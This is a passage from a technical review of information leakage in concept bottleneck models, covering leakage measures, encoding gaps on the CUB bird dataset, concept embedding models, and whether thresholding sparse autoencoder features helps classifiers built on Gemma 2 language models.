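I(y; soft | hard) = H(y | hard) − H(y | soft, hard)

H(y | hard) is the average uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains given the hard concepts. H(y | soft, hard) is the average uncertainty that remains given both the hard concepts and the soft scores.

In the earlier example with four equally likely classes, a single threshold sorts the classes into two pairs. Knowing the pair leaves two equally likely classes, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the continuous score leaves no uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The encoding gap is 50 percentage points.

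Leakage and the encoding gap can differ, partly because leakage in this sense can't be negative, while the encoding gap can. In the earlier example, the label is positive only if two concepts are both active, so the on/off pattern fully determines the label and leakage is zero. The encoding gap is −25 points because thresholding makes the rule linear.

Leakage can also be positive when the encoding gap is zero, because the gap only measures information that changes a linear probe's answers. Suppose that among images with a given hard concept, 75% belong to class A and the rest to class B. The soft score divides these images into two equal groups, one with 95% in A and the other with 55%. The remaining uncertainty about the class falls from 0.81 to 0.64 bits, so the leakage is 0.17 bits. But A is still the best guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 75% and the encoding gap is zero.

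The result also depends on whether "hard" means the model's thresholded scores, as in an encoding gap, or the human annotations. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the annotations instead. If s stands for the scores, d for the thresholded scores and c for the annotations, their measure has two parts:

I(y; s | c) = I(y; d | c) + I(y; s | d, c)

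The term I(y; d | c) measures the leakage that remains after thresholding. For example, two equally common species may both be annotated as having striped tails, while the concept predictor misses the stripes on every image of one species but on none of the other. The thresholded scores then distinguish the species by the predictor's errors. This leakage is one full bit, but it needn't cause any encoding gap.

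To estimate their measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the annotations alone and another on annotations and scores together. The estimate is the average, over test inputs, of

log₂ [ p(correct class | s, c) / p(correct class | c) ]

If adding the scores doubles the probability of the correct class on every input, the estimate is 1 bit. They tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how much outside information entered the scores, and the estimates generally followed that amount. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity can't be, and random forests often produced negative estimates. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A preliminary test on jointly trained models gave lower leakage for higher λ, as expected, but they haven't validated the measure on real data.

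Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate leakage with a single decision tree. The tree first sorts images by yes/no concepts, then can split the resulting groups further using the continuous scores of concepts it has already used. They count the uncertainty that an extra split removes as leakage. In one group from a task with the digits 6, 8 and 9, an extra split removed 0.23 bits after sequential training and 0.97 bits after joint training. The method can also locate leakage. On bird photographs, yes/no concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the tree could separate them by checking whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%.

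Scores can also leak information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes inter-concept leakage from task leakage. Inter-concept leakage means that the score for one concept carries more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does:

I(score for concept i; concept j) > I(concept i; concept j)

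Task leakage is measured the same way, with the class in place of concept j. These comparisons can miss leakage, because a score may lose some information about its own concept while gaining an equal amount from other sources. The conditional measure I(y; s | c) avoids this problem by counting only the information that s adds about the class y once c is known.

Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent yes/no concepts and defined the class as positive if at least two were present. A jointly trained model with only two of the concepts predicted the class with an AUC of 0.999, while the true values of those two concepts gave 0.875. Each of the model's two concept scores also predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although it should have been 0.5 because the concepts were independent.

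### What hard concepts lose and how to recover it

Hard (yes/no) concepts prevent the label predictor from using the strength of each concept score, but they usually lower accuracy. Havasi and colleagues say this happens because the concept set may lack information needed to identify the class, and because ordinary concept predictors ignore correlations between concepts.

The hard model samples yes/no concepts according to their predicted probabilities, instead of simply thresholding each score, and averages the label predictor's outputs. If fur has a probability of 0.6, the prediction for an animal with fur gets 60% of the weight and the prediction for one without fur gets 40%. The model can therefore take uncertainty into account even though its label predictor receives only zeros and ones.

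Sampling each concept separately can produce impossible combinations. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, each with probability 50%. Independent sampling gives the animal both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Havasi and colleagues instead use an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one at a time and uses the earlier answers to predict each new one. Once it has sampled "fur", it can set the probability of scales to zero. A soft model can learn from its scores which concepts occur together, and the autoregressive predictor recovers this information.

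An autoregressive predictor can't supply information that the concepts lack. For this, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra yes/no units without names that the model learns to use for predicting the class. They also define a completeness score:

C = I(y; concepts) / I(y; concepts, input)

C is 1 if the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the class. In the four-class example, a yes/no concept supplies one of the two bits, so C = 0.5. Havasi and colleagues report that, with both changes, hard models are about as accurate as soft ones, predict concepts more accurately and respond better to human corrections.

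Whether a side channel avoids leakage is debatable. Espinosa Zarlenga counts it as a route for leakage because it passes on information that no named concept expresses. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that it sacrifices interpretability and that irrelevant hard concepts can leak too. The random-concept experiment supports the latter point: a hundred meaningless yes/no concepts predicted whether digits were odd or even with 78% accuracy. The side channel does have the advantage that its contribution is separate from the named concepts, so Havasi and colleagues can estimate how much the model relies on it and make predictions without it.

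### Is leakage harmful?

Many researchers regard leakage as a defect because concept bottleneck models are supposed to restrict the information that reaches the label predictor. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual models don't do this. Training a unit to predict a concept ensures that the unit contains information about the concept, but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They therefore add a penalty on information unrelated to the unit's concept. If the penalty worked perfectly, thresholding the scores at a suitable point should reduce accuracy very little.

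Leakage can make the class prediction worse when a user corrects a concept score. One advantage of concept bottleneck models is that they allow such corrections, called interventions, in which the user replaces a wrong score with 0 or 1. If the fur score also encodes "cat", setting it to 1 deletes that information, even when 1 is the correct value for fur.

However, a continuous score may carry class information simply because it expresses justified uncertainty. Suppose two species are equally common, and a concept is visible in 60% of photographs of one and 90% of the other. If a model can recognise the species but the relevant body part is out of view, it should give scores of 0.6 and 0.9. These scores are perfectly calibrated because they match how often the concept is present. Yet they identify the species completely, and I(y; s | c) is 0.91 bits out of a possible 1. The same problem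 arises with the overlapping blobs, where Lockhart and colleagues treat uncertainty as legitimate but the formula counts it as leakage. The measures can't distinguish a score that hides a class label from one that accurately reflects doubt.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model that relies only on the named concepts can't be accurate. Ragkousis and Parbhoo likewise found that leakage decreased on a bird dataset as they added more of the available concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies the class information that the concepts lack and can still be separated from the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

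To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong class predictions when all named concepts are set to their true values. The main test uses only 22 bird concepts. A leaky model with 500 additional unnamed units identified the species with 73.31% accuracy, against 47.61% for an independently trained model without them. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model responded better to interventions.

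The leaky model trained with the extra term and the independent model used similar concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor, and on average 4.31 of the five matched. Two independent models trained with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Some leaky models trained without that term barely responded to interventions, so the benefit depends on how researchers train the model.

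These results are good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections. They are weaker evidence about score strengths, because much of the leaked information in the main example is probably carried by the 500 extra units rather than by differences between concept scores, such as 0.6 versus 0.9. The new training term also made jointly trained models without extra units respond to interventions, which suggests that the approach isn't limited to side channels.

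Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This seems wrong for a model that thresholds its scores and passes only the resulting yes/no concepts to the label predictor. Those concepts determine every class prediction, including the mistakes, so a user who knows the label predictor can reproduce them all. The incomplete concepts only fail to explain the true class. Leakage may make the model more accurate, but a user who reads only the yes/no concepts can then no longer work out its predictions.

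## Can the predictions of bird-classification concept models be rebuilt from their concept scores?

Linear probes can rebuild the predictions only in part, and how well depends on the model and on how its concepts were labelled. Saralajew and colleagues trained two kinds of concept model to identify birds, then fitted linear probes to the models' concept scores. The probes came within four percentage points of an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy. For a concept embedding model, they fell short by 7 or 15 points, depending on the labels. Thresholding the scores lowered the probes' accuracy by up to 13 further points with one set of labels and by almost nothing with the other.

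### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, the standard image collection for testing concept bottleneck models. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes were present and rated their certainty about each mark.

The crowdworkers weren't bird experts, and Koh and colleagues found their marks noisy. One worker might call a belly red while another calls the same species' belly reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings", every crow photograph is marked so. They then dropped concepts that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

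By-image labels are the crowdworkers' original marks for these 112 concepts. By-class labels are the results of the vote, so they are the same for every photograph of a species. Most work on CUB uses by-class labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that the vote improves performance but can make a model less fair.

By-class labels don't depend on what a particular photograph shows. A crow with its wings out of view still counts as having black wings, and a colour that appears in only a minority of a species' photographs counts as absent from all of them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the by-class and per-image labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so about 20 of the 112 labels differ for an average photograph. Keeping only the per-image labels that workers were most certain of, about 55% of the total, raises agreement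 to just 84%.

A model can get every by-class label right by recognising the species and looking up its concepts. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model needs cues to the species to reach concept accuracy well above 82%, because a model that followed the visible evidence would disagree with the by-class labels as often as the crowdworkers do. This assumes that the crowdworkers are right. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present and the by-class label marked it as absent, and some of the workers' marks are presumably mistakes. A model that avoided these mistakes could exceed 82% without recognising the species.

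Better evidence comes from checking which part of the photograph produces each concept score. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that computes each score from a patch 33 pixels wide, and measured how often the highest-scoring patch was close to the right part of the bird. With by-class labels, the patch was close for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With by-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. By-class labels evidently make a model more likely to predict body concepts from the head, which distinguishes bird species well.

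### How a concept embedding model can bypass its scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from squeezing all information through one number per concept. Their model computes two vectors from the photograph for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It also computes the probability p that the concept is present, then mixes the vectors:

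c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The label predictor is a single linear layer that receives the mixed vectors, while users see only the probabilities. In the models that Saralajew and colleagues trained, each vector has 16 entries, so the label predictor receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers and a user sees 112 probabilities.

Suppose two species both have red wings, and the model gives "red wing" a probability of 1 for both. The mixed vector is then c⁺. The network computes c⁺ from the photograph, so c⁺ can be (1, 0) for one species and (0, 1) for the other. The label predictor can therefore distinguish the two species even though their concept scores are identical.

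Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "white wings" fall into two groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and that birds of the same species lie close together within each group. When they trained a model on only 28 of the concepts, linear probes on its vectors predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. They regard this accuracy as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but vectors that only identified the species would also predict the missing concepts, because every bird of a species had the same concept labels.

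In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that stronger training on the concepts removes extra information from the probabilities, but the vectors then carry more information about other concepts. They also note that concept embedding models identify CUB species about as well when up to 90% of the concepts are missing from training as when none are.

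This kind of bypass isn't necessarily a defect. When a user corrects a concept, the model swaps one vector for the other, and both can carry the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is one reason such models still respond well to corrections.

### Three gaps

Saralajew and colleagues compare native accuracy with the accuracy of linear probes on the continuous scores, on the thresholded scores and, for the concept embedding model, on the mixed vectors. This gives two gaps besides the encoding gap:

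bypass gap = native accuracy − Acc(probe on continuous scores)

embedding gap = Acc(probe on vectors) − Acc(probe on continuous scores)

A positive bypass gap means that the model is more accurate than a linear probe on its concept scores. A positive embedding gap means that the vectors give a linear probe class information that the scores don't. The following accuracies are averages over three random seeds:

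| Labels | Model | Native | Continuous probe | Binary probe | Bypass gap | Encoding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By image | Concept embedding | 67.52% | 52.21% | 38.76% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| By image | Concept bottleneck | 58.20% | 57.16% | 52.06% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| By class | Concept embedding | 76.91% | 69.68% | 69.54% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| By class | Concept bottleneck | 72.64% | 69.03% | 68.45% | 3.6 | 0.6 |

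The embedding gap is 16.3 points with by-image labels and 5.3 points with by-class labels. A probe on the vectors comes close to native accuracy in both cases, so the class information missing from the scores must be in the vectors.

With by-image labels, the concept embedding model is more accurate than the bottleneck model, but its binary scores are much less useful to a probe. This may be because the bottleneck model can improve its class predictions only by putting class information into its scores. The embedding model can put that information into its vectors instead.

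The bottleneck model's bypass gap needs a different explanation, because its label predictor receives only the concept layer as input. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the label predictor is a single linear layer, so a linear rule on the same inputs could match it exactly. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the label predictor is trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe is fitted afterwards.

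The scale of the scores could also contribute. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model classified 80.1% of photographs correctly when its label predictor received scores before the sigmoid, and 77.6% when it received probabilities. A gap of a few points would be unsurprising if the probe received probabilities and the label predictor did not.

The by-image encoding gaps are probably not due to chance. If the two probes' results vary independently between seeds, the gap is about eight standard errors for the embedding model and three for the bottleneck model. The by-class gaps are within about one standard error of zero. These standard errors are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds.

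### Why the encoding gap almost vanishes with by-class labels

With by-class labels, each species has its own vector of 112 zeros and ones, so yes/no concepts are enough to identify it. They are also enough for a linear probe. Let k be the binary code of a species and d the on/off pattern of a photograph, and write |k| and |d| for the number of ones in each. The number of places where they differ is

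|d| + |k| − 2·(k · d)

Since |d| is the same for every species, the species with the nearest code has the highest value of 2·(k · d) − |k|. This value is linear in d, so a linear probe can use it as a logit. If the model predicts every concept correctly, the probe is always right. Parisini and colleagues confirmed that a classifier trained on the true CUB concepts reaches 100% accuracy, and 83.6% after they removed a large share of the concepts.

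The codes also tolerate some errors. The concept embedding model gets 94.9% of the by-class concepts right, so it gets about six of the 112 wrong for an average photograph, but the binary probe still identifies the species 69.5% of the time.

Thresholding also removes less graded information when the labels are by-class. A model trained on by-image labels may score the same concept at 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for another, as in the earlier example of justified uncertainty. By-class labels would be 1 for both species in every photograph, so training pushes both scores towards 1.

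Koh and colleagues' original results fit this account. With by-class concept labels, a label predictor trained on the true zeros and ones reached 76.0% accuracy, and one trained on continuous predicted scores reached 75.7%, so training on graded scores had no advantage. The difference isn't an encoding gap, because both label predictors received continuous predictions at test time.

Labels that depend on the class can make even meaningless concepts useful for predicting it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested VLG-CBM, a method that labels a concept as present only on images of particular classes. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM was nearly as accurate on CUB as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. Labelling each concept across images of all classes substantially reduced accuracy for both random and real concepts.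 A small encoding gap with by-class labels may therefore show only that the model's yes/no concepts identify the class, not that the model recognises those concepts in the photograph.

The larger by-image gaps may come from the choice of threshold, so they don't prove that a probe needs the full strength of each score. A threshold of 0.5 can turn every score for a rare concept into 0, even when the scores separate the classes.

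Saralajew and colleagues don't state the threshold for their binary probes. Tuning the threshold for each concept might recover some of the 13.5 points, but they report no results for this.

All these results come from CUB, and the near-zero encoding gap depends on its by-class labels, which are unusual in giving every image of a species the same concept labels. In Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray data, two x-rays with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels. A small gap on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the gap would be small on such data.

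### More accurate than the true annotations

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts alone predict the species by training classifiers directly on the marks that crowdworkers gave each image. The best classifier, a network with two hidden layers, correctly identified 37.5% of the test photographs. A linear classifier and a method based on decision trees did slightly worse. Using only the marks with the highest certainty lowered accuracy further, probably because this discarded too many marks.

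The concept bottleneck model's by-image scores give 52.1% accuracy even after thresholding. Its binary concepts therefore contain more information about the species than the true binary annotations do. Leakage can cause this, since a concept predictor's errors may depend on the species, and thresholding doesn't remove them.

But a concept predictor can also exceed 37.5% by being less noisy than a single crowdworker, because it learns from thousands of marks and can average out individual mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues provide some evidence for this in an appendix. A model trained on by-image labels, which are individual workers' marks, matched those labels on 80% of pairs. Its predictions matched the by-class labels, which are majority votes, on 84%, although it had never been trained on the votes. The same result would occur if the model recognised the species and predicted its typical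 concepts, so it doesn't rule out leakage.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band" rather than a strict limit. They place their most restricted model within it, with a continuous probe accuracy of 42.8% for by-class labels and 25.2% for by-image labels. A band wide enough to include both figures is a weak test, and the by-class comparison is also doubtful because the true by-class labels would allow 100% accuracy, not 37.5%.

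### How the design of the model changes the gap

The restricted model is the end point of an ablation, a series of experiments that change one part of a model at a time. It differs from a standard concept bottleneck model in four ways:

- **Local evidence.** Its backbone, the part of the network that processes the image, is BagNet-33, which computes each feature from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. A standard ResNet50 can use most or all of the photograph.
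- **Separate heads.** Each concept has its own projection of the backbone's features, called a head, instead of sharing one with all the other concepts.
- **Cosine scoring.** A score is the cosine of the angle between a feature vector and a learned concept vector, so it lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. The model takes the highest score over all patches.
- **Concept-only training.** The network learns only from concept labels, and a linear probe then predicts the species.

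All the models in the following table use cosine scoring and by-class labels:

| Backbone | Heads | Training | Continuous probe | Binary probe | Encoding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts | 72.11% | 72.59% | −0.5 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts | 64.66% | 60.57% | 4.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts | 42.82% | 45.97% | −3.2 |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts | 20.63% | 13.40% | 7.2 |
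| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts and species | 54.95% | 55.29% | −0.3 |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts | 32.04% | 31.81% | 0.2 |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts | 15.92% | 12.62% | 3.3 |

A probe can learn much less from the scores when the model sees only small patches of the image. With separate heads and concept-only training, the continuous probe's accuracy falls from 72% with ResNet50 to 16% with BagNet-9, which uses patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The encoding gap doesn't change steadily with patch size. It is close to zero for ResNet50, negative for BagNet-33, close to zero for BagNet-17 and positive for BagNet-9. Non-local evidence therefore adds class information to the scores, but it doesn't necessarily make that information depend more on how strong the scores are.

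Sharing a head produces a positive gap with both backbones, so by-class labels don't guarantee a gap near zero. With BagNet-33, the gap is less than two standard errors because the accuracies varied widely between seeds, but the ResNet50 result is much more consistent.

Cosine scoring may explain why shared heads do worse after thresholding. A single vector can't point in the direction of several concepts at once. If it lies midway between 16 perpendicular concept vectors, its cosine with each is only 0.25, and its cosine with any concept perpendicular to all 16 is 0. A small disturbance can move an absent concept above the threshold or a present one below it. The ordinary bottleneck model also predicts its concepts from shared features but doesn't use cosine scoring, and its by-class gap is only 0.6 points.

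Surprisingly, thresholding raised the restricted model's accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%, and Saralajew and colleagues don't explain why. With by-class labels, the correct value of every concept is 0 or 1, so differences among scores on the same side of the threshold may mostly reflect pose, lighting or photo quality. Thresholding would remove this noise. In support of this, the same design trained on by-image labels had a positive gap of 3.4 points.

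The penalty on the probe's weights might also contribute, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example. If a typical concept scores 0.3 when present and −0.1 when absent, the continuous probe incurs a penalty about six times as large as the binarized probe's for the same effect. Saralajew and colleagues report that all their probes converged, so the fits were finished, but the penalty could still have been unsuitable.

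They also gave these probes no bias, so that a photograph without evidence for any concept would get the same score for every species. This works for binary patterns, where an absent concept is 0, but in the continuous scores an absent concept may be close to −1. The missing bias probably didn't cause the improvement, though, because leaving it out should hurt the binary probe more, if anything. The nearest-code rule needs no bias when patterns and codes use −1 and 1, because every code has the same length, but with 0 and 1 it needs the term −|k|.

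The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The continuous probe averaged 42.82% accuracy across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so no seed can have been more than about 0.2 points from the average. But in the earlier comparison with species codes, the continuous probe reached 44.99% on a model of the same design, so either that model or its probe must differ from those behind the average. The binary probe still leads by 2.6 points in that comparison, but a two-point change in the continuous probe's accuracy is almost as large as the improvement itself.

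The ablation doesn't test every combination of design choices. For example, it has no ResNet50 trained on both concepts and species, and it doesn't repeat the experiments with shared heads or different patch sizes using by-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a backbone can change more than the patch size. The ordinary bottleneck and embedding models use a different backbone, ResNet18, and photographs that aren't cropped around the bird, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with those in the ablation.

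### The length of the feature vector

In a standard concept bottleneck model, the score for a concept is the dot product of a feature vector g, which all concepts share, and a weight vector w for that concept:

score = ‖w‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖g‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. A score can therefore be large because the feature vector points towards the concept or because it is long. When Saralajew and colleagues analysed one such model, the product of the lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores and the angle 0.3%. Photographs with longer feature vectors also tended to have more concepts with extreme scores (correlation 0.575).

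To test whether length matters for classification, they trained further versions in which one or both vectors had a fixed length of 1:

| Fixed length | Variance explained by length | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.7% | 82.8% | 39.8% |
| Feature vector | 65.1% | 81.2% | 18.3% |
| Weight vectors | 99.5% | 83.6% | 40.4% |
| Both | 0% | 81.6% | 3.4% |

Fixing both lengths barely changes concept accuracy but reduces species accuracy to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the lengths carry class information.

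If so, thresholding should substantially reduce probe accuracy. As with the earlier hyperplanes through the origin, the sign of a score depends only on the angle, so thresholding at zero removes the length. Yet with by-class labels, thresholding reduced the bottleneck model's probe accuracy by only 0.6 points. If the threshold was zero, a linear probe evidently needed very little information from the length.

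The 99.7% also comes from a weak model with 39.8% species accuracy, so it may not hold for the main bottleneck model, which reaches 72.6%. A large share of the variance may not contain a large share of the class information, because length may vary for reasons unrelated to the species.

The collapse to 3.4% may be a training problem rather than a loss of information. In the ablation, ResNet50 with a shared head also uses only angles, yet a probe on its continuous scores identifies the species 64.7% of the time. So scores that ignore vector length can still contain a lot of class information. Unlike the model that collapsed, however, this one compares vectors at many positions in the photograph and was trained only on the concepts.

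### What the probes were trained to predict

Saralajew and colleagues set out to test whether a model's predictions can be reconstructed from its concept scores, but they trained the probes to predict the true species instead of the model's predictions. The bypass gap therefore compares the probe's accuracy with the model's and doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often their predictions match. For the bottleneck model with by-image labels, the gap is only one percentage point, but fidelity could be anywhere from 15% to 99%.

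A large accuracy gap is more informative. For the embedding model with by-image labels, accuracies of 67.5% and 52.2% mean that the model and the probe disagree on at least 15.3% of photographs. The linear probe therefore doesn't reproduce the model's predictions, though a nonlinear classifier, or a linear one trained on the model's outputs, might do better with the same scores.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested the embedding model's own predictions by blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the wing for "black wings". The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, while the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. This fits the idea that much of the evidence reaches the label predictor through the vectors. But blurring one part can slightly change the scores of many concepts, and those changes together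 might also be enough to alter the prediction.

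## Does thresholding sparse autoencoder features help or hurt classifiers built on language models?

Two 2025 studies of the same published sparse autoencoders reached opposite conclusions. Gallifant and colleagues found that thresholded features classified texts about as well as continuous ones or better, and made them their default. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues repeated the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that thresholding made the classifiers worse. Neither paper reports an encoding gap, since one gives F1 scores and the other gives how often a classifier outperforms the others.

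### Two tests on the same language models

Gallifant and colleagues studied three of Google's open Gemma 2 language models. The 2B and 9B models have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 9B-IT is a 9B model trained further to follow instructions. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. From each set of autoencoders, they picked the one whose number of active features per token was closest to 100.

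The main tasks were to detect toxic texts, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules). The researchers summed each feature over all tokens of a text and thresholded the sum at 1. They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token before summing. Logistic regression then predicted the label from either the continuous sums or the thresholded ones.

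With continuous values, keeping more features per token improved the results. Thresholding these selected features could make the results worse. Thresholding the full set matched the best result from the selected features without requiring any ranking, although continuous selected features sometimes did slightly better. Most of the scores appear only in charts, but the text gives an average F1 above 0.85 for the two larger models.

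The favourable result therefore compares thresholded features from the full set with continuous features from a selection, so both the thresholding and the set of features differ. When the selection stays the same, thresholding can hurt, as Kantamneni and colleagues also found. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about the full set.

An appendix on dictionary size gives some further evidence for thresholding the full set of features. Scores fell as the dictionaries grew, fastest for continuous features, though this doesn't by itself mean that continuous features scored lower. A logistic probe with tens of thousands of continuous inputs may overfit more easily.

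Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes than raw activations. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising ungrammatical sentences, fake news or texts that mention a living room. Most of their probes used only the last token of each text. To compare with earlier work, they also took each feature's maximum over all tokens, kept the 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on those.

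They measured success by win rate, the share of tasks on which the feature probe had a higher AUC than the alternatives:

| Feature probe (continuous) | Alternatives | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Raw activations, last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Raw activations, last token | 19.6% |
| Best of both | Raw activations, last token or pooled by attention | 8.7% |

Attention pooling gives each token a learned weight, so the probe can concentrate on the tokens that matter for the task.

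Kantamneni and colleagues then thresholded the pooled features at 1 and repeated the experiment. In an appendix, they describe the result as worse than without thresholding, but in the conclusion they say only that thresholding doesn't significantly help. They chart the win rates for the thresholded probes but don't give their AUCs, so the loss could be small.

Win rates are also a coarse measure here. The paper mentions 60 tasks, but its table of results lists 46, and the percentages above correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. On 21 of those 46 tasks, an ordinary last-token probe has an AUC of at least 0.99, so a tiny change in AUC can decide which method wins. A few such changes can move the win rate considerably.

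### How the designs differ

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 9B-IT, three layers each | Gemma 2 9B, one layer |
| Pooling over tokens | Sum | Maximum |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Features | Whole dictionary (16,000 to 131,000), or the strongest on each token | 128 with the largest difference between classes |
| Penalty on the probe's weights | Squared weights (L2) | Absolute weights (L1) |
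| Metric | Macro F1 | Win rate based on AUC |
| Tasks | Mainly toxicity, jailbreaks and harmful prompts | Varied yes/no tasks |
| Alternatives | Last-token probe, word frequencies | Last-token and attention-pooled probes |

The last row is relevant to whether sparse autoencoders are useful, but not to whether thresholding is. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared their features only with raw activations from a single token. Even against that baseline, the features had only a small advantage in one of Gallifant and colleagues' tables, which covers toxicity in several languages. Macro F1 ranged from 0.751 to 0.798 for the full feature set and from 0.747 to 0.794 for the last-token probes. The features did better in seven of twelve settings and worse in four.

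Neither team varied the factors in the other rows one at a time while comparing thresholded with continuous features, so the explanations below are conjectures, some with more indirect support than others.

### Sums grow with the length of the text

Thresholding may have helped Gallifant and colleagues because it removes much of the effect of text length, which summing introduces. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, with an average strength of a when active. In a text of n tokens, its expected sum is

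n · p · a

If tokens are independent, and every active value exceeds the threshold, the probability that the thresholded feature is on is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an average strength of 4, this gives:

| Feature | Measure | 20 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, on 5% of tokens | Expected sum | 4 | 400 |
| | Chance of being on | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Rare, on 0.05% of tokens | Expected sum | 0.04 | 4 |
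| | Chance of being on | 1% | 63% |

The expected sum is always a hundred times larger in the longer text. After thresholding, the common feature barely depends on length, but the rare one still does. Thresholding therefore removes most of the effect of length on common features, but the overall pattern of active features still depends on length because longer texts turn on more rare features.

These differences in length can be very large. For example, *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which predicts earnings surprises, sums Gemma Scope features over up to 20,000 tokens of a conference call.

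A maximum depends much less on input length than a sum does. The continuous probe of Kantamneni and colleagues may therefore have had less unwanted variation for thresholding to remove, so thresholding may have mainly removed useful information about activation strength.

The two studies may have used nearly the same kind of thresholded features. Gemma Scope's autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets every activation below a certain level to zero. If that level is above 1 for a given feature, every active value exceeds 1. Both the sum and the maximum over tokens then exceed 1 exactly when the feature is active on at least one token. In that case, the studies differ in what they compare the thresholded features with, not in how they threshold.

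Some activations in these dictionaries are far above 1. Kantamneni and colleagues list five ungrammatical sentences that one feature detected, with activations from about 14 to 23. But these are the strongest examples, so they don't show how small active values can be. Checking the lowest active value of each feature would show this.

Removing length can also hurt, because length sometimes predicts the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that could identify each of three categories of news articles with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it responds to text length. According to its automatic description, the feature detects mathematical or programming notation.

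Dividing each sum by the number of tokens would also remove the effect of length, but it dilutes a concept that appears only once. For detecting "living room", averaging one dictionary's features over tokens gave an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.998 for taking the maximum. A fairer control would keep the sums and give both probes the text's length as an extra input. If length explains the benefit of thresholding, the continuous probe should then match the thresholded one.

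### Many features or a selected few

The number of features could also explain the disagreement. Many binary units can jointly preserve information that each loses individually. A probe on a full dictionary can use thousands of related features, so losing their activation strengths may matter little. A probe on 128 features has fewer ways to make up for the loss. The L1 penalty can further reduce the number of features the probe uses, since it tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

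The results of Gallifant and colleagues fit this explanation, since thresholding did worse when they kept only the strongest features on each token. But keeping only the strongest features also makes zeros ambiguous. If a token has 100 active features and only the strongest 50 are kept, a feature can be zero because it was inactive or because it ranked below the top 50. This ambiguity, rather than the smaller number of features, might explain the drop.

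Using more features doesn't always help, either. On toxicity in several languages, 50 features from a late layer of 9B-IT, again chosen by the difference between class averages, reached a macro F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the full set from the same layer.

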